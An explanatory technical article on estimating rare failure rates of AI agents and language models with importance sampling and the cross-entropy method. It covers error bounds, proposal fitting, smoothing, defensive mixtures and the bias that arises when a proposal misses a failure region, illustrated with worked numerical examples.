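# Estimating rare failure rates of AI agents with cross-entropy importance sampling

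## Why rare agent failures are hard to count, and how reweighted sampling helps

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating how often a rare event happens. An evaluator samples from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the alteration. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable altered distribution automatically. Analysts in finance and manufacturing used importance sampling long before researchers applied it to language models and to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running code, editing files or calling other software, usually with a language model choosing the next step.

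The goal is to estimate the agent's failure rate μ, the probability that a run fails. The evaluator decides what counts as a failure, such as a wrong answer, a harmful reply, or the deletion of a file that should have been kept. If μ is one in ten, counting failures over a few hundred runs is enough to estimate it, but this becomes difficult when the agent almost always works.

Even very rare failures matter when agents handle many tasks. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user gave an agent one task a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work through a smaller case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with a million queries a day at the same rate. That gives an average of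 one harmful output a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

Headline percentages can hide large differences in failure rates. An accuracy of 99.9% looks much like one of 99.999%, but the first means 1,000 failures in a million queries and the second means 10 (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*). The more harmful the failure, the smaller the rate worth measuring. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers rates as low as one in a billion for runs that delete a production database or make an irreversible financial transaction. A small test will almost certainly miss such events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to volumes up to a thousand times larger.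 Importance sampling is an attempt to measure the small probability directly.

### The price of counting

Direct sampling, also known as naive Monte Carlo, means running the agent n times on cases from the distribution of interest and dividing the number of failures by n. If the runs are independent, the error of the resulting estimate μ̂ follows from the binomial distribution:

standard error = √(μ(1 − μ)/n)

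relative standard error = √((1 − μ)/(μn)) ≈ 1/√(μn)

The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is the useful measure here, since an error of 0.001 is harmless when μ is 0.1 and ruinous when μ is 0.00001. Setting it equal to ε and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1/(με²)

Estimating a failure rate of μ = 10⁻⁵ with ε = 10% takes ten million runs, which matches Kim and colleagues' figure. At a minute per run, one machine would need nineteen years. The 10% is a standard error, so a 95% confidence interval would still extend about 20% either side of the estimate.

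In n runs with failure rate μ, the expected number of failures is μn, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(μn) when failures are rare. A relative standard error of ε therefore requires about 1/ε² failures, or 100 for 10%, however low the rate. Successful runs add almost nothing to the precision. *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation* (Lam, 2021) gives the equivalent result for a single run, a relative error of about 1/√μ, which grows without limit as failures become rarer.

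### When nothing fails

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs without a failure. If its true rate is 10⁻⁵, a clean record of that length still has a probability of about 37%, so the record is poor evidence that the rate is any lower. It does support an upper bound. Take the rate U at which n clean runs would have a probability of only γ:

(1 − U)ⁿ = γ, so U = 1 − γ^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, γ = 0.05 and U is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A hundred thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms in a detector of machine-written text and finds that at least 2,995 clean trials are needed to bring the bound below one in a thousand.

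| Failure rate μ | Runs for a 10% relative standard error | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound below μ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | about 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | about 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | about 3 billion |

The general version, for any number of failures k, is the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability γ/2, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. Software computes both ends as quantiles of a beta distribution; *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the formula for the lower one. A single failure in 100,000 runs gives a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower. When Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million runs, the upper end of their interval was 5.3 × 10⁻⁶.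 This is 5.3/n rather than 3/n because they use 99% confidence and split the remaining 1% between two tails.

"Exact" means that the interval's coverage, the share of repeated intervals that contain the true rate, never falls below the nominal level. This guarantee needs independent runs, a common failure probability, and a value of n chosen beforehand. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode for this reason. The guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator keeps adding runs until the tally looks good, or if a thousand test cases are light rewordings of twenty.

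Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic to show a limit of benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it is weak evidence for the lower rate. Even on 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a given rate against one half as large if the higher rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur still sees value in benchmarks for more common harms, since 299 clean prompts are enough to put the 95% upper bound on a harm rate below 1%.

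### Random tasks and random outputs

In each run, both the task and the model's output are random. Users ask for different things, and a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) randomly from a probability distribution. Let r(x) be the probability that the agent fails on task x. The failure rate in deployment is the average of r(x) over the tasks that users send.

Agents that fail in very different ways can have the same average failure rate, μ. For example, a brittle agent might fail every time on one task in 100,000 and never on the others, while an erratic agent might fail with probability 10⁻⁵ on every task. Both have μ = 10⁻⁵. Retrying after a failure will almost always work with the erratic agent, but never with the brittle one. Rerunning one ordinary task a million times would probably reveal the erratic agent's failures but not the brittle agent's.

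*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two effects with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a score into the variance of the expected score across questions and the variance among answers to the same question, averaged over questions. The brittle agent's variance is all between tasks, while the erratic agent's is all within them. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same split and also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

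Real systems' results often vary between attempts at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent that operates a computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. It therefore had a mix of successes and failures on about 42% of tasks. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

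Input-space estimation estimates how often an agent fails over random tasks, and so how often users will run into something it gets wrong. In the purest version, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the model always outputs its top-scoring token, so only the input varies, and the probabilities of interest range from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Output-space estimation, which Yang and colleagues use, holds the task fixed and treats the model's output as random, to estimate how often that particular request will go wrong. Kim and colleagues estimate failures over random tasks, but their model's answers also vary. They reduce this variation by taking a majority vote over several answers to each task, counting a tie as a failure.

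### Sampling where the failures are

Adversarial testing finds failures far faster than direct sampling does. But a prompt that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs, as Yang and colleagues observe. Importance sampling also seeks failures out, and it keeps the accounts needed to recover the rate. The notation is the same for tasks and for outputs:

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
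|---|---|
| x | a case: a task, or the model's output on a fixed task |
| f(x) | 1 if the agent fails on x, otherwise 0 |
| p, target distribution | the distribution for which the evaluator wants the failure rate, ideally that of deployment |
| μ, failure rate | the probability of failure under p |
| q, proposal distribution | the distribution that the evaluator samples from, with failures common |
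| w = p/q, importance weight | the correction for having sampled x from q |
| support | the set of cases to which a distribution gives probability above zero |
| failure region | a set of cases in which the agent fails; there may be several |
| n and N | the number of runs in direct sampling, and the number of draws from q |

For N independent draws x₁, …, x_N from q, the estimator is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

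Its expected value is μ, since each term has expectation

Σₓ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

= Σₓ p(x) · f(x) = μ

The q cancels, provided that q gives some probability to every failing case that p can produce.

For example, suppose an agent books appointments and p is uniform over a million possible requests, so each has p = 10⁻⁶. The agent fails on ten of them, all among the 1,000 requests that mention 29 February, so the true failure rate is μ = 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who suspects that leap days cause failures sends 90% of draws to those 1,000 requests and spreads the other 10% over the rest. Each leap-day request then has q = 0.0009 and a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.0009, or 1/900. Of 10,000 draws, about 9,000 are leap-day requests, and 1% of those fail, giving about 90 failures. The raw failure rate is 0.9%, which is 900 times too high. The weighted estimate is 90 × (1/900) ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁵, which equals μ.

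The number of failures would vary around 90 with a standard deviation of about 9.4, or a relative standard error near 10.5%. Direct sampling would need about nine million runs to match that precision. All of that reduction in runs comes from a correct guess about dates. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a bad proposal q can leave any single estimate far off. Lam calls the method a "double-edged sword" because a poor proposal can make the variance much worse than that of direct sampling.

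The evaluator must also be able to calculate both p(x) and q(x), which is simple when a template generates the tasks and harder for free text. Parulekar and Liu avoid the calculation by searching the model's internal activations through intermediate levels. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate proposal because it samples more from promising partial outputs. The weights also don't correct for a badly chosen p. Kim and colleagues use a p that is uniform over the names and numbers in a maths template, so their μ is the failure rate for that template and may differ from the rate on questions people actually ask.

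### The ideal proposal

The best proposal would make every draw return the same number. When each case either fails or passes, that proposal is p restricted to the failures and rescaled to sum to one:

q⋆(x) = p(x) · f(x)/μ

Under q⋆, every run fails and has weight p/q⋆ = μ, so a single draw would give μ exactly, with zero variance. q⋆ raises the probability of every failing case by the same factor, 1/μ, so the failures keep the proportions they have under p.

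An evaluator cannot use q⋆ directly because its formula contains μ, the number being estimated. Running the agent on cases from p and keeping only the failures does produce draws from q⋆, but each draw takes about 100,000 runs when μ is 10⁻⁵, and the evaluator still could not calculate the draws' weight, which is μ. A proposal should still imitate q⋆ by producing failures often and keeping the failing cases in roughly their original proportions.

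The formula changes slightly when the outcome on a given task is random. Kim and colleagues write the ideal as p(x) · r(x)/μ, the distribution of failing tasks in deployment. This is a sensible target, but the proposal over tasks that minimizes variance is proportional to p(x) · √r(x), because tasks that fail only occasionally should be drawn more often than their share of the failures. The two are the same when every task either always fails or always passes, and majority voting pushes tasks in that direction. Kim and colleagues approach their ideal without knowing μ by using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits q to the weighted failures found so far.

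## How the cross-entropy method learns where failures are

The operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein published the forerunner of the cross-entropy method in 1997. It estimated the probabilities of rare events in random networks by searching for the proposal that gave the estimate the smallest variance. Two years later, Rubinstein replaced the variance with a measure that is easier to minimize. The same procedure could also solve hard optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) is the standard introduction and covers both uses.

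### Fitting the proposal to the failures

Since an evaluator cannot use the ideal proposal q⋆ directly, the cross-entropy method settles for the distribution closest to it within a family that is easy to sample from. Kim and colleagues choose a family in which each part of a test case varies independently. One of their maths templates, for example, asks what percentage of a fish's length the remoras clinging to it add up to. It has five slots, or factors: a name (10 values), a kind of fish (3 values) and three numbers (20, 30 and 5 values). That makes 90,000 possible questions, but a proposal with independent factors needs only 68 probabilities, one for each value:

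q(x) = q₁(x₁) · q₂(x₂) · … · q₅(x₅)

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

KL(q⋆‖q) = Σₓ q⋆(x) ln q⋆(x) − Σₓ q⋆(x) ln q(x)

The first sum does not involve q, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing Σ q⋆(x) ln q(x). With a minus sign in front, that sum is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Substituting q⋆(x) = p(x) · f(x)/μ turns the problem into

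maximize (1/μ) Σₓ p(x) · f(x) · ln q(x)

Here μ is only a constant multiplier. It changes the height of the maximum but not the q that attains it, so the evaluator can drop it. The remaining sum runs over every failing case, and the evaluator estimates it by importance sampling from the current proposal, q_t:

maximize (1/N) Σₙ w(xₙ) · f(xₙ) · ln q(xₙ), where w = p/q_t

This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit in which successful runs count for nothing and each failure counts w times.

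With independent factors, ln q is a sum of one term per factor, so the evaluator can fit each factor separately. Let C(v) be the total weight of the failures in which a factor has the value v. The task is to maximize Σ C(v) ln q(v) while keeping the probabilities q(v) summing to one. At the maximum, the ratio C(v)/q(v) is the same for every value, which gives

q(v) = C(v) / Σᵤ C(u)

The new probability of a value is its share of the weighted failures. If sharks appear in 40% of the failures by weight, the fitted proposal gives sharks a probability of 40%. This solution is a table of frequencies, whereas minimizing the variance directly would usually take numerical optimization, as de Boer and colleagues point out.

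The KL divergence also limits how precise an estimate can be. If D is the divergence between q⋆ and the proposal, the relative standard error is at least √((e^D − 1)/N), according to *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022). In direct sampling, q = p, so D = ln(1/μ) and the bound equals the familiar √((1 − μ)/(μN)). For μ = 10⁻⁵, D is 11.5. To reach a relative standard error of 10% with 10,000 draws, the evaluator must reduce D to 4.6 or less. Even then, the error may be higher than 10%, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

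The exact KL divergence heavily penalizes a proposal that gives almost no probability to a failing case, because the term ln(q⋆/q) grows without limit as q approaches zero there. But the evaluator can calculate only the sampled version of the sum, which includes only the failures found so far. If no draw has reached a failure region, the fitted proposal can give that region almost no probability without increasing the sampled sum.

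### The algorithm step by step

Kim and colleagues' algorithm repeats the fit for a fixed number of rounds and then estimates μ.

1. Start with every value of a factor equally likely.
2. Draw N test cases from the current proposal q_t, choosing each factor separately, and run the model on each.
3. Keep the cases that fail. If there are none, leave the proposal unchanged and go to the next round.
4. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q_t(x).
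5. For each factor, calculate each value's share of the total failure weight.
6. Smooth the result: the new probability is ζ times that share plus (1 − ζ) times the old probability. Repeat from step 2 until the last round.
7. Mix the final proposal with p, so that a share λ of draws comes from p and no weight exceeds 1/λ.
8. Draw a fresh sample from the mixture, average f(x) · w(x) over it, and calculate a confidence interval using the normal approximation.

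They use ten rounds of between 500 and 100,000 draws each, with ζ = 0.1 and λ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

A single update is easy to do by hand. For example, a factor has four values, a to d, each with probability 0.25, and three draws fail, with values a, a and b. If p is uneven and gives the third failing draw twice the probability that the proposal does, the weights are 1, 1 and 2.

| Value | Old probability | Failure weight | Share of failure weight | New probability (ζ = 0.1) |
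|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| b | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| c | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| d | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

Two failures had value a and one had value b, but the two values get equal shares because the failure with b represents twice as much of the target distribution as each failure with a. Without weights, the shares would have been two thirds for a and one third for b.

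The weights matter more in later rounds. Once the proposal favours a, more failures will include a simply because the evaluator draws a more often, and dividing by q_t cancels that effect. The optimization version of the method has no weights because it aims to converge on one best answer. De Boer and colleagues report that its proposals often collapse onto a single case. Code written for optimization therefore needs the weights added before anyone uses it to estimate a failure rate.

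### What smoothing preserves

Without smoothing, values c and d would drop to probability zero after that one update. No later draw could contain them, so no later update could restore them. Chan and colleagues call this the zero count problem. It is common when samples are small, and it biases estimates strongly downward because failures involving the lost values are left out of the total.

With ζ = 0.1, a value absent from all the failures in a round keeps 90% of its probability. After ten rounds it still has at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original probability. Because no value's probability falls to zero, the estimator stays unbiased.

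These losses multiply across factors, however. If none of the five values in a question about remoras has appeared in any failure, the question's probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its initial level. Kim and colleagues' popcorn template has eight factors, so a question's probability can fall to 0.02% of its initial level. Such questions remain possible, but a sample of a few thousand draws may well contain none of them.

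Smoothing also slows down learning. Even if every failure has the same value of some factor, ten rounds can move only 65% of the other values' probability to it. For the remora factor with 30 values, the critical value rises from about 3% to 66%. A larger ζ concentrates the proposal faster, but unseen values also lose probability faster. De Boer and colleagues found that values of ζ between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best, but they were studying optimization, where the aim is to discard poor candidates. After ten rounds, an unseen value keeps 0.6% of its initial probability at ζ = 0.4 and one part in ten billion at ζ = 0.9.

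Chan and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative that replaces the maximum-likelihood table with a posterior predictive distribution. In its simplest form, this means adding a small count to every value before calculating the shares. The added counts have much more effect after three failures than after three thousand, so an unseen value loses probability as evidence accumulates. Under smoothing with a fixed ζ, an unseen value loses 10% of its probability in every round that has a failure, even if the round has only one.

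### When the first rounds find nothing

The method fits the proposal to sampled failures, but the early rounds have to find failures without a fitted proposal to guide them. Kim and colleagues start from a uniform proposal, which is also their target distribution, so the first round is direct sampling. If that round produces no failures, the proposal doesn't change and the second round is direct sampling too.

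With μ = 10⁻⁵, ten rounds of 1,000 draws find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. In the other 90% of attempts, the evaluator learns from 10,000 direct runs only that μ is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. Ten rounds of 100,000 draws would almost certainly find some failures, but would require a million runs. The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues report estimating from observed failures is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, ten rounds of 1,000 draws find at least one failure about 82% of the time. They set aside nine combinations of model and template because about 100,000 cases had produced no failures.

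When a round finds only one failure, all of the failure weight belongs to that case, and every table shifts towards its values. In the remora template, one update makes that exact question 36 times as likely as before. Questions that share some of its values also become more likely, which is useful if they tend to fail too. But if there are several failure regions, the next round's draws shift towards whichever one happened to be found first.

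The classical remedy is to give every run a graded score S(x) and count the run as a failure only when its score reaches some level γ. In each round, the evaluator sets a temporary threshold that the top 1% to 10% of draws exceed, treats those draws as failures, and refits the proposal to them. The next round's draws score higher, so the evaluator can keep raising the threshold until it reaches γ. De Boer and colleagues advise using this version when μ is below about 10⁻⁵, because a direct fit would then have almost no failures to use.

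"A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method" gives the example of a network of five links with random lengths, in which a "failure" means that the shortest path from one end to the other has a length of at least 2. Each round used 1,000 draws, and the 10% with the longest shortest paths set the threshold. The threshold was 0.58, 1.03, 1.50 and 1.92 in the first four rounds and reached 2 in the fifth. By then, the average lengths of the first two links had risen from 0.25 and 0.40 to 1.69 and 1.90, while the third link's average had barely changed. A final 100,000 draws gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 3%. Direct sampling needed 100 million draws for the same precision.

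The method does not need a sharp cut-off. Chan and colleagues use an "improved" version that counts every draw as a partial failure, to a degree that depends on how close it came to failing. Over the rounds, they tighten what qualifies as "close" until only real failures count.

Engineers can often calculate a suitable score from measurements of the system. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2025) scores a power grid by adding up how long each monitored line stays overloaded after a fault. A brief overload is a near miss, and small changes to the same conditions may produce a longer one. Many agent failures can't be graded this way, because an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong and a file either still exists or doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the models Kim and colleagues studied, tends to get 35 × 43 wrong,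 but a correct answer to 35 × 42 gives no sign that the model is likely to fail on a nearby problem.

The share of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' majority votes could serve as a substitute score, although their algorithm uses only the verdict. An evaluator could also count how many steps of a forbidden action an agent completed. Either score helps only if it rises as the search gets closer to the failures that matter. The share of wrong votes would favour questions that the model answers inconsistently, and an isolated question that it always gets wrong might have no such questions near it.

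A better initial proposal can also help avoid a cold start. Tong and Stadler (2022), in *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*, use derivatives of a simulator to find the most probable failure and centre the first proposal there. Usable derivatives are rarely available for an agent, but failures from adversarial testing or user reports could provide the starting point instead. Starting from known failures does not in itself bias the estimate, because the importance weights correct for the difference between the proposal and p, wherever the search began. However, it ties the search to the kinds of failure that people already know about.

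### Failures that depend on combinations

Independent factors can represent a single failing combination well. If 35 × 43 were the only product a model got wrong, the proposal could put most of its probability on 35 in one table and on 43 in the other. Suppose the model also fails on 20 × 17. The first fitted table then gives weight to 35 and 20, and the second to 43 and 17, so half of the proposal's draws are 35 × 17 or 20 × 43, which the model gets right.

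The waste grows with the number of factors. If the only failures are two equally likely cases that differ in all five factors, the best tables give probability one half to each of the two failing values of every factor. Each failing case then has probability 1/32, so only one draw in 16 fails. The relative standard error is √(15/N), so reaching 10% takes 1,500 draws, while the ideal proposal would need one. With eight factors, it takes 12,700 draws. Direct sampling needs far more draws than either when failures are very rare, so the method can still be useful when its independence assumption is false.

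In other cases, fitting the tables can't help. For example, suppose an agent moves files between three folders (a source, a destination and a backup), each chosen from the same 100, and fails only when all three are the same. There are 100 failing cases out of a million, so μ = 10⁻⁴. Among the failures, every folder is equally common in every position. The best-fitting tables are therefore uniform, and the best independent proposal is direct sampling. Tables fitted to only a few failures would favour whichever folders happened to appear in them.

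A mixture can represent such patterns. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) uses K sets of independent tables, each with its own share of the draws. One set could cover 35 × 43 and another 20 × 17. In the paper's tests on networks with interdependent components, the mixture clearly outperformed a single set of tables.

Mixtures are harder to fit, because nobody knows which set of tables each failure belongs to. The usual procedure alternates between estimating how likely each failure is to belong to each set and refitting the sets accordingly. Its result can depend on the starting point. The evaluator also has to choose K, which Chan and colleagues do with a standard criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. More tables mean fewer failures per table and a greater risk of overfitting.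 Even a flexible mixture is fitted only to the failures already found.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous systems that make a series of decisions. Methods that search for individual failures may settle on one kind, perhaps the most likely or the first they find. An estimate of the failure rate needs a proposal that covers every kind that contributes to it, so Corso and colleagues train several proposals and combine their draws.

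### Reusing the learning draws

The simplest valid procedure fixes the proposal after the learning rounds, draws a fresh sample from it, and computes the estimate from that sample alone. Discarding the earlier results seems wasteful, since ten rounds of learning can take more compute than the final estimate. The evaluator can also include draws from the learning rounds, provided that each draw is weighted by the proposal that produced it.

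Let μ̂_t be the estimate from round t, with weights p/q_t. The proposal q_t depends on earlier results but is fixed before round t begins, so the expected value of μ̂_t given those results is μ, as long as q_t covers every failing case. Owen and Zhou (2019) show in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* that the estimates from different rounds are also uncorrelated. A weighted average of the estimates is unbiased if the evaluator chooses each round's share of the average in advance.

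Using the final proposal's weights for all the draws would badly bias the estimate. First-round draws come from p, so failures appear among them at their natural rate. If the final proposal makes those failures 20 times as likely, its weights for them are 1/20, and the first-round estimate would be 20 times too low. Kim and colleagues count the learning draws towards their total and say the final estimate can reuse them "directly", but they do not specify the weights, and their written algorithm takes a fresh sample.

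Later rounds should usually get a larger share, because their proposals are better. Owen and Zhou recommend giving round t a share proportional to √t, so the tenth round counts about three times as much as the first. If the variance in round t falls as 1/t^y, with y between 0 and 1, the combined estimate's variance under this rule is at most 12.5% higher than with the best possible shares.

It is tempting to weight each round by its estimated precision instead, but for rare events this biases the result downwards. Suppose two rounds of equal size find 2 and 8 failures, all with the same weight. The plain average is 5. The estimated variance is roughly proportional to the number of failures, so weighting by its inverse gives

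(2/2 + 8/8) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 3.2

The unlucky round looks more precise because it found fewer failures. A round with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so it would receive all the weight in the average.

Tong and Stadler also test a scheme that divides p by the average of all the proposals used, rather than by the one that produced the draw. This usually reduces the variance, but there is no proof that it is unbiased, because a draw that fails changes the later proposals and so affects its own weight. For example, say one of two equally likely cases fails, so μ = 0.5. The evaluator draws once from p, raises the failing case's probability to 0.9 if the draw fails, and then draws again. The estimate averages 0.5 when each draw is weighted by its own proposal, but 0.464 when the proposals are averaged. With thousands of draws per round, each draw has little influence on later proposals,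 and Tong and Stadler saw no noticeable bias in their experiments.

Deciding when to stop based on the results can bias the estimate even when every weight is correct. Suppose each round gives an estimate of either 0 or 2μ, with equal probability. An evaluator who accepts a first result of 0, but runs a second round and averages the two if the first result is 2μ, will report 0.75μ on average. Accepting a first result of 2μ and running a second round only after a 0 gives an average of 1.25μ. Tong and Stadler fix the number of rounds in advance partly for this reason, and Kim and colleagues also use a fixed number. Running the whole procedure several times and publishing only the narrowest interval favours low estimates, because the runs that miss the most failures tend to have the smallest estimated errors.

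## What goes wrong when the proposal misses a failure region

Importance weights can correct for failures that the proposal produces too often or too rarely, but not for failures that it never produces. The estimator is unbiased only if q(x) > 0 for every case x that p can produce and the agent can fail on. Statisticians call this the support condition. The proposal can skip cases that the agent always handles correctly, as the ideal proposal q⋆ does.

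When q breaks the condition, the expected estimate adds up only the cases that q can produce:

E[μ̂] = Σ_{q(x)>0} q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

= Σ_{q(x)>0} p(x) · f(x)

= μ − Σ_{q(x)=0} p(x) · f(x)

The last sum is the probability, under p, of the failures that q never draws, and the expected estimate falls short of μ by that amount. This shortfall does not depend on the number of draws N, because each draw has the same expected contribution. More draws bring the average closer to this low value, and the reported standard error shrinks. If the outcome on a task is random, the same proof holds with r(x), the probability of failing on x, in place of f(x).

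An exercise in *Monte Carlo Integration II* (2020), a set of lecture slides, shows how large the shortfall can be. Students estimate the average of a function of a standard normal variable. The function has humps at 3 and 6, but they sample only between −8 and −1. The true average is about 0.075, but their estimate converges to about 0.000015, the contribution of that interval alone.

A proposal can also satisfy the support condition and be nearly useless. Yang and colleagues call a proposal "under-covered" when it gives important failures far too little probability. The estimator's long-run average is still correct, but most runs never draw those failures and come out low, while a few draw one with a huge weight and come out far too high.

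### An example with two failure regions

Suppose a test template has six factors with ten values each, which makes 10⁶ equally likely scenarios. The agent always fails when the first four factors all have value 1 (region A) or all have value 2 (region B), and never fails otherwise. The last two factors can take any value, so each region contains 100 scenarios and has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The true failure rate is μ = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

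The evaluator begins with a pilot of 10,000 uniform draws, which hits each region once on average. The probability of missing a given region is (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The pilot therefore finds both regions with probability 0.40, neither with probability 0.14, and exactly one with probability 0.47.

Suppose the search finds only region A, and the evaluator makes the proposal uniform over A. Each scenario there has q = 0.01 and a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Every draw fails and has that same weight, so every run gives an estimate of exactly 10⁻⁴, half the true rate, with a standard error of zero.

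This proposal would be ideal for a different agent that failed only in A. The final draws would look identical for both agents, so the evaluator cannot determine from those draws which agent is being tested.

Some analysts divide the weighted failures by the total weight of all draws instead of by N, as the ordinary estimator does. In this example every draw is a failure, so that ratio would give an estimated failure rate of 100%. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, points out that the ratio requires q to cover everything p can produce, including the cases that pass, which is a stronger condition than the ordinary estimator needs. Even then, the ratio can be a poor choice for small probabilities. Hesterberg tested it on an event with a probability of 1%, using a proposal centred on the edge of the event. The ratio's mean squared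 error was about 60 times that of the ordinary estimator, and the ratio did worse than direct sampling.

### What a defensive mixture fixes

Hesterberg also proposed a simple safeguard, partly in answer to a textbook warning that importance sampling in many dimensions was risky because nobody could guard against a badly wrong proposal. The evaluator takes a fixed share λ of the draws from p:

q_λ(x) = λ · p(x) + (1 − λ) · q(x)

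Since q_λ(x) is at least λ · p(x), the mixture can produce every case that p can, and the support condition always holds. For the same reason, no weight exceeds 1/λ. The cap on the weights also limits the variance. The expected square of a single draw's contribution is

Σ q_λ(x) · f(x) · w(x)² = Σ p(x) · f(x) · w(x) ≤ μ/λ

The corresponding figure for direct sampling is μ, so for rare failures the mixture's variance is at most about 1/λ times that of direct sampling with the same number of draws. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the fitted proposal is less trustworthy.

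Now suppose we add a 10% defensive mixture to the proposal that covers only A, and take 10,000 final draws. About 9,000 land in A, each with a weight of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, and together they contribute 10⁻⁴ to the estimate. The number landing in A has a standard deviation of 30, so the relative standard error of this contribution is 30/9,000, or 0.33%.

Only the 1,000 or so draws from p can reach B, and each does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The expected number of hits in B is 0.1, so about 90% of runs have none. In those runs, the estimate is still 10⁻⁴, with a 95% confidence interval that extends less than 1% either side. Their effective sample size also looks excellent, because all their failures have equal weight. A hit in B has a weight of 10 and adds 10/10,000 = 10⁻³ to the estimate, so a run with one hit gives about 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than five times the true rate.

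The estimate is still correct when averaged over many runs. Region A contributes 10⁻⁴ and region B contributes 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴. However, almost no single run produces an estimate close to that average.

With the three values of λ that Kim and colleagues used, the two-region example would give the following results for 10,000 final draws:

| λ | Runs that miss B | Relative standard error those runs report | Estimate with one hit in B | True relative standard error |
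|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.33% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 158% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.65% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.0% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 71% |

Direct sampling with 10,000 draws also has a relative standard error of 71%. The learned proposal is therefore no more accurate than direct sampling at λ = 0.5 and less accurate at smaller values of λ, although the error estimated from most runs is 1% or less.

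Repeating the final run offers little protection against missing B. With λ = 0.1, ten runs from the same proposal all miss it with probability 0.37, and their estimates then agree almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues similarly note that when an estimator's accuracy is measured from a finite set of repeated runs, those runs may miss the rare, large errors that dominate the mean squared error.

A run that does hit B may look broken, since one draw out of 10,000 supplies about 90% of the estimate. Discarding that draw as an outlier would bring the bias back. The draw reveals a second failure region, so the evaluator can refit the proposal to cover both regions and take a fresh sample, which would give an accurate estimate. But refitting only after such a draw biases the procedure as a whole downwards. About 90% of evaluators who followed this rule would report 10⁻⁴ and the rest about 2 × 10⁻⁴,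 for an average of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Each report is at least as close to the truth as it would be without refitting, but there are no longer large overestimates to offset the low reports.

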